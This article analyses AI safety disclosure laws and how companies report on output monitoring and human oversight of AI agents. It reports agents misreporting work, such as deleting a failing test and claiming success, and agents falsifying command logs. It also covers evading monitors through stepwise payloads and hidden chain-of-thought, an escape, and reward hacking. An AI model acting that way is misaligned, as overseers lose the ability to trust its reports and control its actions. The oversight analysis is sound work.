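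Only the last form concerns safeguards directly. It doesn't require actual harm, as the others do, but the model must have deceived someone. Developers need not report a safeguard that fails through human error if nobody is hurt. On a plain reading, the eleven months in which Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers missed its contractors' traffic would not count as a reportable incident. The gap might have breached Anthropic's framework if the framework promised to cover this traffic, but SB 53 does not require developers to report breaches of their own frameworks.

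California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours once they know enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. In all three states the deadline depends on what the developer knows, so a company with weak monitoring may never have to file a report. The report can be brief. Developers give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description, and the California and New York forms also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Nothing requires the developer to explain which safeguard failed or why.

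The public will see only anonymised, aggregated annual reports, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. These may show how often serious incidents occur across the industry, but readers won't be able to use them to judge any one company's safeguards.

### Redactions and false statements

In all three states, developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and they must keep the unredacted version for five years. Readers should therefore learn that something is missing and roughly why. But a developer could plausibly redact almost any figure about a monitor on cybersecurity grounds, and neither California nor New York has a procedure for checking whether a redaction was necessary.

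The laws also prohibit developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban could cover some omissions. For example, if the company in the opening section's invented example published its detector's 80% recall as a measure of the whole safeguard, a regulator could reasonably call this misleading. But the ban exempts statements that were reasonable in the circumstances and made in good faith, and the company could argue that it had merely reported a standard test result.

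The civil penalties apply only to large developers, although the ban on false statements also covers smaller ones. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, less than 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company subject to it. New York originally set its maximum at $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, but the amendment cut these to $1 million and $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Fines of this size are unlikely to deter frontier developers by themselves. The publicity of a lawsuit over a false safety claim may deter them more.

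### The EU's code of practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) calls for more evidence. Companies sign the code voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the AI Act's duties for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

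A signatory sends its safety framework to the European Commission's AI Office, and sends a model report when it puts a model on the EU market. The model report describes the safety mitigations and their limitations, gives evaluation results, includes any reports by independent evaluators, and explains why the signatory considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. A regulator could use a good model report to judge whether the safeguards work and whether the argument for releasing the model is sound. The public gets less information, because signatories publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summaries can leave out details that would weaken a safeguard or reveal commercial secrets.

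The code requires less disclosure about internal use. The model report must describe how the company uses the model, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". Charnock and colleagues note that neither the code nor SB 53 specifies what information about internal deployments companies must disclose. The report is also tied to a release in the EU, so a model used only inside the company would not normally require one.

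Signatories' deadline for first reporting a serious incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Unlike under SB 53, a theft of weights counts as a serious incident even if nobody is injured.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the underlying duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a company for answering a formal request with incorrect, misleading or incomplete information. The penalty for incomplete answers is useful because safeguard reports more often omit figures than give false ones, but it applies only if the Commission has asked for the information. The Act's rules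 on human oversight, in Article 14, apply to high-risk systems and do not add to what these reports must contain.

### Laws on outside audits

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's briefing, says the act goes significantly further than the laws of California and New York because it requires large developers to hire an independent auditor. The duty to publish a framework begins in Illinois on 1 January 2028, and the first annual audits are due after that date.

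Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's section on frameworks and reports, which requires developers to follow their frameworks and prohibits false statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. An auditor should therefore be able to test a published claim about monitoring against the company's records, which no outsider has a right to do under SB 53. The auditor must also report material deviations, so a safeguard that was missing for eleven months could appear in an audit report if the framework had promised it.

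But a compliance audit checks whether a company follows its framework, not how well its safeguards work. If the company promises "robust monitoring" without setting a minimum recall, the auditor can confirm that a monitor exists and that staff follow the procedures, but has no agreed standard for judging whether the monitor catches enough. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the audit's methods and the information reviewed, so readers should at least be able to tell whether the auditor examined monitoring data or only policy documents.

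The law protects the auditor's independence and access. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, although the developer may require the auditor to read documents on site and take no copies. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials are also entitled only to the redacted version, so they may have to rely on the auditor for the details when enforcing the law.

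California took a different approach when Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. SB 813 provides for the state to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, its sponsor's office called the law a "first-in-the-nation framework" for third-party assessments. But under the enacted text, available in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no developer has to hire such an organisation or undergo an audit.

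SB 813 may still help to create common standards. By 1 January 2028 a state agency must develop criteria for designating auditors, and applicants must submit the metrics and methods they propose to use. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will advise the agency. If they agreed on a way to measure how well a monitor works, regulators elsewhere could adopt it. Developers also have some reason to volunteer for an audit, because a court can consider it when someone claims that an AI system caused harm, though it won't settle the case. Designated auditors must report annually on their own methods and independence, but not on the safeguards of the companies they examine.

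AB 1405 regulates the auditors. California must open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029, according to the official digest of the law reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). From then on, only registered auditors may carry out the audits the law covers. They may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company if their interest in it would impair their objectivity. An auditor gives its report to the company it audited, so outsiders might not see the findings. Together, the two Californian laws should make auditors more trustworthy, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to use one.

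### Federal arrangements

In June 2026 President Donald Trump issued Executive Order 14409, which instructed a group led by the National Security Agency to develop a framework under which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that the White House intends to keep this framework secret and that nobody has to disclose how the group assesses models. The administration also reportedly told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, to stop publishing its assessments.

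Participation is voluntary, although De Mooy suspects that companies cooperate because resisting would be worse for them. She mentions an export control order that shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days during the same period. She accepts that a security review before release is reasonable in principle, but wants the government to publish the criteria for deciding which models are covered, and annual statistics on reviews and their outcomes. Without these, outsiders would learn very little about a company's safeguards from its statement that its model passed the review, because they would not know whether the reviewers had tested the safeguards or had only measured what the model could do.

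Congress could replace this voluntary framework with binding rules. De Mooy discusses two bills, neither of which was law when she wrote in August 2026. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would introduce transparency requirements, independent audits and security testing for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders and the relevant committees after receiving a report of a serious incident. A federal law could also weaken reporting. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so if Congress preempted the state laws and required less, developers might no longer have to file even the quarterly summaries.

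## What must a report on output monitoring contain to be informative?

The American state laws require no figures on monitoring, so each company chooses which to publish. Output monitoring works in stages, and any stage can miss harmful behaviour. A company can therefore publish an accurate and impressive figure for one stage even when the whole system misses more than half of what it should catch.

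### From an agent's action to a human response

Offline monitoring starts with transcripts of an agent's instructions, reasoning, commands and results. The company selects all or a sample of these for the monitor to examine. The monitor, usually another AI model, flags the suspicious ones. Automated filters then discard flags that seem to be false alarms. A person reviews the rest and escalates any behaviour they judge worrying to staff who can stop the agent, revoke its access or repair the damage.

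Suppose an internal coding agent deletes a failing safety test and reports that every test passed. The monitor may never receive the transcript because an engineer ran the agent from a custom script. If the monitor does receive the transcript, it may classify the deletion as routine tidying. If it flags the deletion, a later filter may discard the flag because the engineer had asked the agent to clean up the folder, or a busy reviewer may dismiss it for the same reason. The deletion goes undetected in each case, but the company would have to fix a different part of the system.

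*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes how the early stages can fail when a company exempts some traffic from monitoring, mistakenly sends high-risk activity to a weaker monitor, or keeps incomplete records. The records can also be false. In July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, they learned to falsify the log of their commands, so the transcripts no longer matched their actions. A monitor that reads only transcripts is unlikely to detect this.

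It also matters how much of the transcript the monitor reads at once. IT Brief UK describes a case from OpenAI's earlier monitoring system in which an agent built a payload (code for getting round a restriction) in small steps so that no single step looked obviously wrong. A monitor that judged each command separately would probably have missed it. In standard internal coding deployments, OpenAI's monitor read the full conversation, including the agent's written reasoning and tool outputs. Developers can disclose this much about what a monitor reads with little risk to security, and it helps outsiders judge which kinds of sabotage the monitor could notice.

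### What GovAI found

GovAI found published material on offline monitoring from only two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Both test their monitors with synthetic attacks. GovAI concluded that outsiders could not tell from either company's figures how effective its monitoring was overall.

Anthropic's figure leaves out the correct flags that later filters discard, while OpenAI's covers only the cases that employees noticed. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had independently flagged, which is a recall of 100% on those cases. But employees are much more likely to notice an agent that wipes a folder they were using than one that introduces a subtle error into an experiment. If the monitor misses the error too, the case never enters the comparison. According to Blockchain News, the monitor also caught behaviour that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. Statisticians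 can sometimes use the overlap between two detectors' catches to estimate how many cases both missed, but the simplest method assumes that the detectors work independently. That assumption is poor here, because an obvious case is easy for both to catch.

GovAI recommends that companies do five things:

1. report the fraction of model output that they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. report the fraction of synthetic attacks that the pipeline sends to a human reviewer
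3. report the fraction of those that reviewers escalate
4. report the time between an attack and its detection
5. make sure that synthetic attacks resemble the attacks a real misaligned model might carry out

The second item combines the monitor and the filters in a single figure. This is sensible because a company can publish the figure without revealing how its filters work or which one is weakest. The second and third figures are informative only if the company also meets the fifth recommendation.

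*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), a paper on how far companies have handed the review of AI work over to AI systems, also calls for a measure of the whole process. The measure would combine gaps in coverage, failures by AI monitors and failures by human reviewers, with special attention to how well people detect problems. GovAI's list follows attacks through the monitoring pipeline, but the *Handoff* measure would also cover whether staff catch what the monitors miss. A company whose engineers read their agents' work closely could do badly on GovAI's figures and still catch a fair amount of sabotage. If its engineers had stopped reading that work, the company would depend entirely on the pipeline.

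### How much the whole pipeline catches

The invented figures below follow 1,000 harmful transcripts through a pipeline. Each percentage applies to the transcripts that got through the stage before.

| Stage | Share that continues | Harmful transcripts remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor examines the transcript | 95% | 950 |
| Monitor flags it | 90% | 855 |
| Flag survives later filters | 70% | about 599 |
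| Reviewer escalates it | 80% | about 479 |

The pipeline catches 48% of the harmful transcripts (0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.80). The company could truthfully report that its monitor flags 90% of attacks. If it followed GovAI's recommendations, it would instead report coverage of 95%, a 63% chance that a synthetic attack reaches a reviewer (0.90 × 0.70), and an escalation rate of 80%. Readers could then multiply these three figures to get the 48%.

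They could also see where the pipeline loses attacks. If the company improved its monitor so that it flagged 99% of attacks, the pipeline would catch 53%. If it instead adjusted the filters so that 90% of correct flags survived, the pipeline would catch 62%. A company that publishes only its flagging rate therefore has a reason to improve that rate, even when improving the filters would catch more attacks.

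The calculation assumes that harmful transcripts are as likely to reach the monitor as harmless ones. If half of the harmful transcripts came from the unmonitored 5% of traffic, the same pipeline would catch only 25% of them.

The result may be too pessimistic in one respect, because serious sabotage may take several separate acts and the company may need to catch only one. With a 48% chance of catching each act, it would catch at least one of five about 96% of the time if the chances were independent. But they may well not be, because a monitor that misses the first act because it doesn't recognise that kind of sabotage will probably miss the other four too. A report could reveal such a gap by grouping results by type of attack, since an average of 90% might come from a monitor that catches nearly all attacks of nine types and none of the tenth. The developer could publish the spread of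 results and name the weak type only to a regulator.

### How many tests, and how many false alarms?

If a company tests its monitor with 50 synthetic attacks and the monitor flags all of them, the true miss rate may still be well above zero. A monitor that misses a fraction *p* of attacks has a (1 − *p*)^50 chance of catching all 50. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 5.8%, so at the usual 95% confidence level the company can rule out only miss rates higher than roughly 6%. Dividing three by the number of tests gives a good approximation of this limit. The company would need about 300 tests without a miss to rule out a miss rate above 1%, and about 3,000 to rule out one above 0.1%.

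The tests also have to be independent. Companies can produce synthetic attacks quickly by varying a few templates, but a monitor that detects one variant is likely to detect the others. If the 50 attacks came from five templates and the monitor treated all variants of a template alike, the company would in effect have run only five tests, and the true miss rate across templates could be as high as 45%. A report therefore needs to give the number of distinct attacks as well as the total.

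Realism is harder to express as a number. OpenAI explains in its December 2026 post *How we measure alignment* that models are getting better at recognising artificial test environments, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may be easy for the next to identify. This does not always affect behaviour as expected. In one study, models that often reasoned about how they were being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. If a model writes in its reasoning that it is probably in a test, the transcript may also be easier for a monitor to flag than a real attack.

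OpenAI has a promising way to make the attacks more realistic. It gives other AI agents a large computing budget to search for situations in which a model misbehaves, then checks whether its safeguards would detect the misbehaviour. Because the misbehaviour comes from the model itself, the company does not have to guess what sabotage would look like. But these auditing agents find only the misbehaviour they can induce, so they would find little in a model that behaves well whenever it detects signs of an audit.

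False alarms are the other limit on monitoring, even when a monitor's recall and false-positive rate look excellent in a report. If 10 of a million transcripts are harmful, a monitor with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1% would flag 9 harmful transcripts and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only about 1 alert in 110 would be real.

This is why companies put filters between the monitor and the reviewer. The alerts in this example amount to about 0.1% of transcripts. The *Handoff* paper reports that less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches dedicated human safety review. At that rate, the filters would have to discard more than nine alerts in ten before anyone saw them. If they removed 99% of the false alarms and 30% of the real ones, about 10 false alarms and 6 real cases would reach the reviewers. That would make the reviewers' job manageable, but it would lose almost 3 of the monitor's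 9 detections. The trade-off may be reasonable, but an outsider who sees only the 90% figure cannot tell that the company made it.

### OpenAI's layered system

OpenAI has published more about its monitoring than any other developer, in a series of posts from August to November 2026. In August, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the company extended monitoring beyond its riskiest internal deployments and frontier training runs to more of its models' tool use. It aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. Staff were then to pause the activity unless they established within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. This rule applied to all reinforcement learning (training in which a model earns rewards for good results) and all evaluations that involved tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6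 Sol. OpenAI later extended it to all tool use by GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model it released in September.

OpenAI estimated that the monitoring added 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covered. This unusual disclosure is helpful because it suggests that the monitoring was more than a token effort, and it gives regulators some idea of how much computing power other companies would need for similar monitoring. However, it doesn't show how much the monitoring catches.

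OpenAI's post of 29 October describes a monitoring system that uses linear probes as its first layer. In the second layer, a model reads the monitored agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it finds something suspicious, an investigating agent in the third layer reconstructs the case from the monitored agent's full history and can run code to examine the evidence. Separate investigators look for incidents that need intervention and for behaviour worth studying. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before deciding whether to alert a person. This comparison is a good defence against agents that falsify their transcripts, because they would also have to falsify the network logs.

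Coverage depends on the model. According to Diario TI, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For models it considers more capable than the older GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors "most" workloads. It also monitors all internal traffic of its coding agent, Codex.

"Monitored" means different things for different traffic. Frontier training runs and internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model, according to NDTV Profit. For other traffic, the reviewing model sees only what the probes flag and a random 5% of the rest. If the probes fail to recognise some kind of misbehaviour, each instance has only about a 5% chance of reaching the reviewing model. OpenAI can fairly count the probe-screened traffic as covered, but a reader who wants to use the coverage figure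 in a calculation like the one above needs to know whether it refers to the probes or the reviewing model.

The timing of the checks also affects coverage. For frontier training and Codex, the reviewing model runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up memory. An agent can do a great deal in one long turn. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which would limit how much an agent can do between checks.

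Coverage figures also need checking against what the monitor read. Before the expansion, OpenAI had reported that less than 0.1% of traffic, mostly in bespoke or local setups, lay outside its monitoring, according to IT Brief UK. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise, with access to OpenAI's code and staff, intended partly to estimate this share from the outside. According to Diario TI, Rein and Kaufman found that a much larger part of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor might have gone unread that summer. Because traffic can be connected to a monitor that never examines it, a developer should state whether its coverage figure comes from the system's design or from a count of the transcripts examined.

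High-priority alerts typically reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes, but only where paging, the system that calls staff to respond, is switched on. OpenAI limits alerts outside frontier training to office hours, and at the time of the October post it had switched paging off for internal Codex traffic. Diario TI attributes switching it off to false alarms, an example of the rare-event problem. OpenAI could monitor all Codex traffic, but not accurately enough to justify paging staff.

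Under the August rule, staff were to pause an activity if they could not dismiss an alert in time. This works only if someone reads the alert. By October, some critical alerts could pause a workload automatically, and OpenAI was working on a safeguard that would pause a workload if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Automatic pauses may be more valuable than a better monitor for work outside office hours.

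In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central service that can halt research jobs. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that each job must have a valid identification number whenever it requests output from a model. Once a person or a monitoring system triggers a stop, Control Room refuses the job's further requests. This takes up to 35 seconds because authorisations are stored temporarily. If Control Room fails, it denies all requests, so an agent could not keep working by crashing it.

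The 35 seconds are counted from the decision to stop, so they cover only the last and probably shortest part of the response. Before that, the monitor has to examine the activity, the later layers have to investigate it, and an alert may take 15 minutes to reach somebody. To estimate how long a harmful agent could continue, a reader would have to add all these times together. The total could be under an hour for frontier training, or a weekend for an experiment whose alerts can page staff only during office hours.

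Response time matters most for models that employees use in their daily work. In its overview of how it manages risk, published on 18 November, OpenAI explains that internally deployed models may have access to the wider internet and to the company's Slack messages, code and infrastructure, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company therefore relies more heavily on alignment, system-level protections and real-time monitoring for these models. This is hard to reconcile with the October account, in which alerts about internal Codex traffic did not page anyone, unless OpenAI had changed the arrangement in the three weeks between.

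Measured against GovAI's list, OpenAI's disclosures are strong on coverage and weak on detection:

| What GovAI asks for | What OpenAI had published by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Share of output monitored, by type of deployment | Largely supplied, though "most" stands in for a figure for some models |
| Share of synthetic attacks that reach a reviewer | No figure |
| Share of those that reviewers escalate | No figure |
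| Time from attack to detection | Partly supplied: alert targets, typical alert times and two examples |
| Synthetic attacks that resemble real ones | Partly supplied: tests include recorded incidents, but no evidence on how closely the synthetic attacks resemble real ones |

The two examples of timing are a real escape in September, which the monitors flagged within 15 minutes, and a replay of the Hugging Face incident, which they flagged after about 30. The replay is the weaker evidence. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it had used hindsight to improve its monitor's recall for the kinds of behaviour in that incident. If the newer monitors kept those improvements, the replay shows mainly that OpenAI would catch the same attack again.

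OpenAI did publish one comparison of detection rates, in which monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two other models, Terra and Luna. The company acknowledged that it had written the monitor's instructions to suit Sol. The post did not include the rates themselves, according to Diario TI, so readers cannot tell what share of cases even the best monitor missed. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI has called its monitoring of coding agents an early pillar of a safety case, which makes the omission more serious. A safety case argues that a system is safe enough, so it needs to include how often the system's main safeguard fails.

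### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic has been more open with numbers, including unflattering ones. It has published sampling rates as low as 0.02% for some internal traffic. These rates come closer to meeting GovAI's first recommendation than the word "most", which Anthropic used when it later announced that it had expanded monitoring.

Sampling at such a low rate is useful for measuring common behaviour, but it is unlikely to catch a rare attack. Suppose agents produce ten million transcripts in a month and 1% of them contain some minor form of cheating. A sample of 0.02% contains 2,000 transcripts, about 20 of which will show the cheating, which is enough for a rough estimate of its frequency. But a single act of sabotage among the ten million has a 1 in 5,000 chance of landing in the sample. When developers report sampled monitoring, they should say whether they use it to measure common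 behaviour or to stop rare behaviour.

Anthropic has also published a detection rate for its monitoring of reinforcement learning. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* reports that, in tests, the monitoring reliably detected around 90% of known reward hacks, which are tricks that earn a model a high score without doing the task properly. This figure is more informative than OpenAI's comparison between models, but it still corresponds only to the flagging stage in the invented pipeline. The monitoring probably detects a smaller share of new hacks. The result also concerns cheating in training, so it is weak evidence about deliberate sabotage by an agent given access to company systems.

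An outsider could combine the 90% detection rate with the sampling rates only if both applied to the same traffic. Anthropic could make this possible by reporting coverage and detection together in a table, with one row for each type of deployment. A row with full coverage and 90% detection would be reassuring, while a row with 0.02% coverage would show that the monitor is not meant to stop individual acts.

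### Classifiers on public products

In their public products, developers use a different kind of monitoring to block help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A classifier acts during the conversation, usually without a human reviewer, so there are fewer stages where a correct detection can be lost. In the simplest case, the share of harmful requests it blocks is its coverage multiplied by its recall.

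*AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026*, a digest of new research, compares papers by Anthropic and Google DeepMind on such classifiers. Both companies screen traffic with a probe that takes little compute, then use a language model to examine what the probe flags. Anthropic's system examines requests and answers together and targets chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while Google DeepMind's examines only requests and targets cyberattacks. Anthropic achieved strong results against red-teamers, while Google DeepMind found that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method it tried.

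The two results do not show that Anthropic's classifier is better. Cyber misuse is probably harder to detect, because a security engineer testing her own company's network asks many of the same questions as an attacker. A classifier that reads only requests also has less information, since a harmless-looking request can produce a dangerous answer, but it can block a request before the model writes anything.

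The significance of a 1% success rate depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. If the company closed the account after five blocked requests, the chance would be about 5%, unless the attacker could easily open new accounts. A developer should therefore report what happens after the classifier flags a request, as well as how often it flags one. The attempts may also not be independent, because an attacker who finds a universal jailbreak can reuse it to make later requests succeed.

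A report should give the false-positive rate alongside the jailbreak success rate, because a company could reduce jailbreak success to zero by blocking every question about computer security. Publishing both figures also makes it harder for the company to advertise a strict classifier during testing and relax it later without anyone noticing.

Coverage can vary with how customers reach the model. OpenAI runs a version of its misalignment monitoring on external use of tools by models that cross its "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. For programmers, according to Diario TI, this covers tool-use requests made through the Responses API but not through the older Chat Completions interface. Some customers' contracts bar OpenAI from retaining their data, which may limit the context available to the monitor. The monitor can pause a conversation and notify the customer, but it does not routinely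 pass cases to OpenAI's reviewers. These limits are understandable for a monitor meant to catch agents that misbehave on their own, because an agent does not usually choose its interface. They would be more worrying in a misuse classifier, since an attacker would choose whichever interface lacked it.

A classifier's published results can also become less reassuring when the model behind it changes. The classifier usually works alongside the model's own training to refuse harmful requests, and a harmful request succeeds only if both fail. Suppose a model refuses 95% of requests that contain a jailbreak and the classifier blocks 90% of the rest, so that 0.5% get through. If a new model refuses only 90%, the share that gets through doubles to 1%, even though the classifier works as well as before. Something like this may happen in practice. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes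 the system card for two later models, where OpenAI says it adjusted their refusals after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. The most useful figure is therefore the share of jailbreaks that succeed against the whole product, which the developer needs to measure again for each new model.

### When a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Much of the accuracy of monitors for internal agents also depends on the model they watch. Current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor that reads it can often detect the intention as well as the action. BGR's *Frontier AI like o3-mini can cheat to achieve goals* describes an early demonstration from 2025, in which OpenAI had an older model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning of more capable models. Those models sometimes wrote "Let's hack" before they cheated on a programming task,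 so even a weaker monitor could catch them.

According to Blockchain News, monitors that read the chain of thought detected 95% of misbehaviour in 2025 research, compared with 60% for monitors that saw only the final outputs. In the hypothetical pipeline above, if the flagging rate fell from 95% to 60% and the other stages stayed the same, the share of harmful transcripts caught would fall from 51% to 32%. This could happen even if the monitor, the filters and the reviewers were all as good as when the company published its report.

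Training can cause such a fall. OpenAI found that if it lowered a model's reward when its reasoning revealed misconduct, the model could learn to hide the misconduct and continue it. According to NDTV Profit, the company now tries to avoid this by leaving the reward unchanged when a monitor flags a sample during training and keeping the sample in the training data, so that concealing its intentions earns the model no extra reward. This is a reasonable precaution, but the model is still rewarded for the flagged behaviour, and training may reinforce that behaviour unless the company corrects it in some other way.

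The precaution may also be insufficient. In its October post, OpenAI acknowledged that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, had gained more control over what their chain of thought reveals. According to the system card that thezvi quotes, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Thezvi concludes that this kind of monitoring has little value where it matters most, or will soon have little, but he accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

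His conclusion goes further than the evidence he quotes. A model that can evade a monitor in some tests may rarely do so in ordinary work, and OpenAI's later layers also examine actions and network logs, which a model cannot disguise just by controlling its written reasoning. Still, the result is a good reason to distrust old figures. If a company measured its monitor's recall on GPT-6 Astra and then deployed GPT-6.2 Astra internally, the published figure would describe a model less able to evade the monitor than the one in use. OpenAI similarly warns in *How we measure alignment* that evidence which justified confidence in one generation of models may be insufficient for the next.

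Developers can make it much easier to tell when a figure no longer applies by naming the model they monitored, the model that did the monitoring and the date of the test. They can also report recall both with and without access to the chain of thought. If the two results are close, the monitoring depends little on readable reasoning, and a new model is less likely to invalidate the figure. If they are as far apart as 95% and 60%, readers should treat the higher one as provisional until the company has repeated the test on the model its employees are using.

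## What does a human-in-the-loop requirement tell an outsider?

Developers use "human oversight" to describe both the reviewers at the end of a monitoring pipeline and people placed at other points in an agent's work. A reader told only that a human is in the loop doesn't know what that person sees, how long they have to decide, or whether they can still prevent anything.

### Three arrangements

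An incident at Anthropic illustrates the differences. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an internal agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated classifier blocked the attempt. A company that wanted a person to catch it could have arranged this in three ways:

| | What the person sees | Time to decide | Can the person stop the action? |
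|---|---|---|---|
| Approval by staff before an action | The proposed action, such as a change to code, often with a description and test results | As long as the company lets the work wait | Yes, if the agent cannot proceed without approval |
| Review after an alert | A record of what the agent did, and why the monitor flagged it | Set by the company, for example 30 minutes under OpenAI's August rule | Often not, though the reviewer can stop later actions and may be able to repair the damage |
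| Confirmation by the user of a product | A short prompt showing a command, purchase or plan | Often seconds, because the prompt interrupts the user's work | Yes, but the user can often switch the prompts off |

A staff member who had to approve the upload could have kept the report private. A reviewer alerted afterwards would have found it already online. A user who had to confirm the upload could also have stopped it, but she would probably have been thinking about her own task and might not have noticed that the address was public.

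Approval in advance can also come too late to prevent harm from an agent's earlier actions. When an employee reviews an agent's code before it joins the company's codebase, the agent has already run commands, read files and perhaps sent data elsewhere. The company could truthfully report that a person approves every change to its code even if nobody had approved sending the data.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally required users to approve commands and file changes by default. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on several paid plans. In this mode a classifier allows or blocks actions, and the decision returns to the user if it blocks three in a row or twenty in a session. Auto mode is also the default for all Claude Code use inside Anthropic, so the company's own engineers don't normally approve commands one by one.

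### Five useful figures

Five figures would let an outsider judge a human-in-the-loop requirement:

- the share of actions that need a person's decision, for each type of action
- the share of those actions that people approve
- the time they spend on each decision
- their expertise
- the share of planted errors they catch

People may approve a much smaller share of actions than a human-in-the-loop requirement suggests. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off altogether. A regulator who knew only that Claude Code asked for approval by default would have greatly overestimated how often people approved its actions.

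Disclosures about reviewers' expertise should cover how they work as well as their job titles. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand proposed changes or guide their review. This may well help them, but a reviewer who relies on an AI summary is a less independent check, especially if the same model wrote the change. A company could report how often its reviewers read the actual change.

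### What an approval rate can hide

Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A careful reviewer who rejects exactly those 10 approves 99% of the actions. A bored reviewer who rejects 10 at random has the same approval rate, but only about a one in ten chance of stopping any harmful ones. If all 1,000 actions were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve everything, and so would someone who approved every action without reading the prompts. The approval rate depends on both the quality of the agent's work and how closely people check it, so it can't show on its own whether reviewers are paying attention.

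A company can tell the two reviewers apart by planting harmful actions among the ones they review. It might plant 100, all disabled so that they can't run. If the careful reviewer catches 90% of harmful actions, she will reject about 90 of the planted ones, while the bored reviewer will reject about one. As with synthetic attacks on a monitor, the result is useful only if reviewers can't tell which actions are planted, and if the planted actions are about as hard to spot as real harmful ones.

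Claude Code's users approved 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic accepts that most of these prompts were probably for safe commands, but suspects that many users were approving them by reflex. The same users rejected 39% of Claude's plans, which suggests that people engage more with a few substantial decisions than with many small ones. But the rejections don't show that users caught errors, because people also reject a plan when they want something different.

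To measure attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what they believed was a coding study. In each session, it replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%.

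The testers would also have added little to the classifier. It missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught 6 of those. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. People might add more if the classifier sent them only the few commands it was unsure about, because they would be less tired of prompts.

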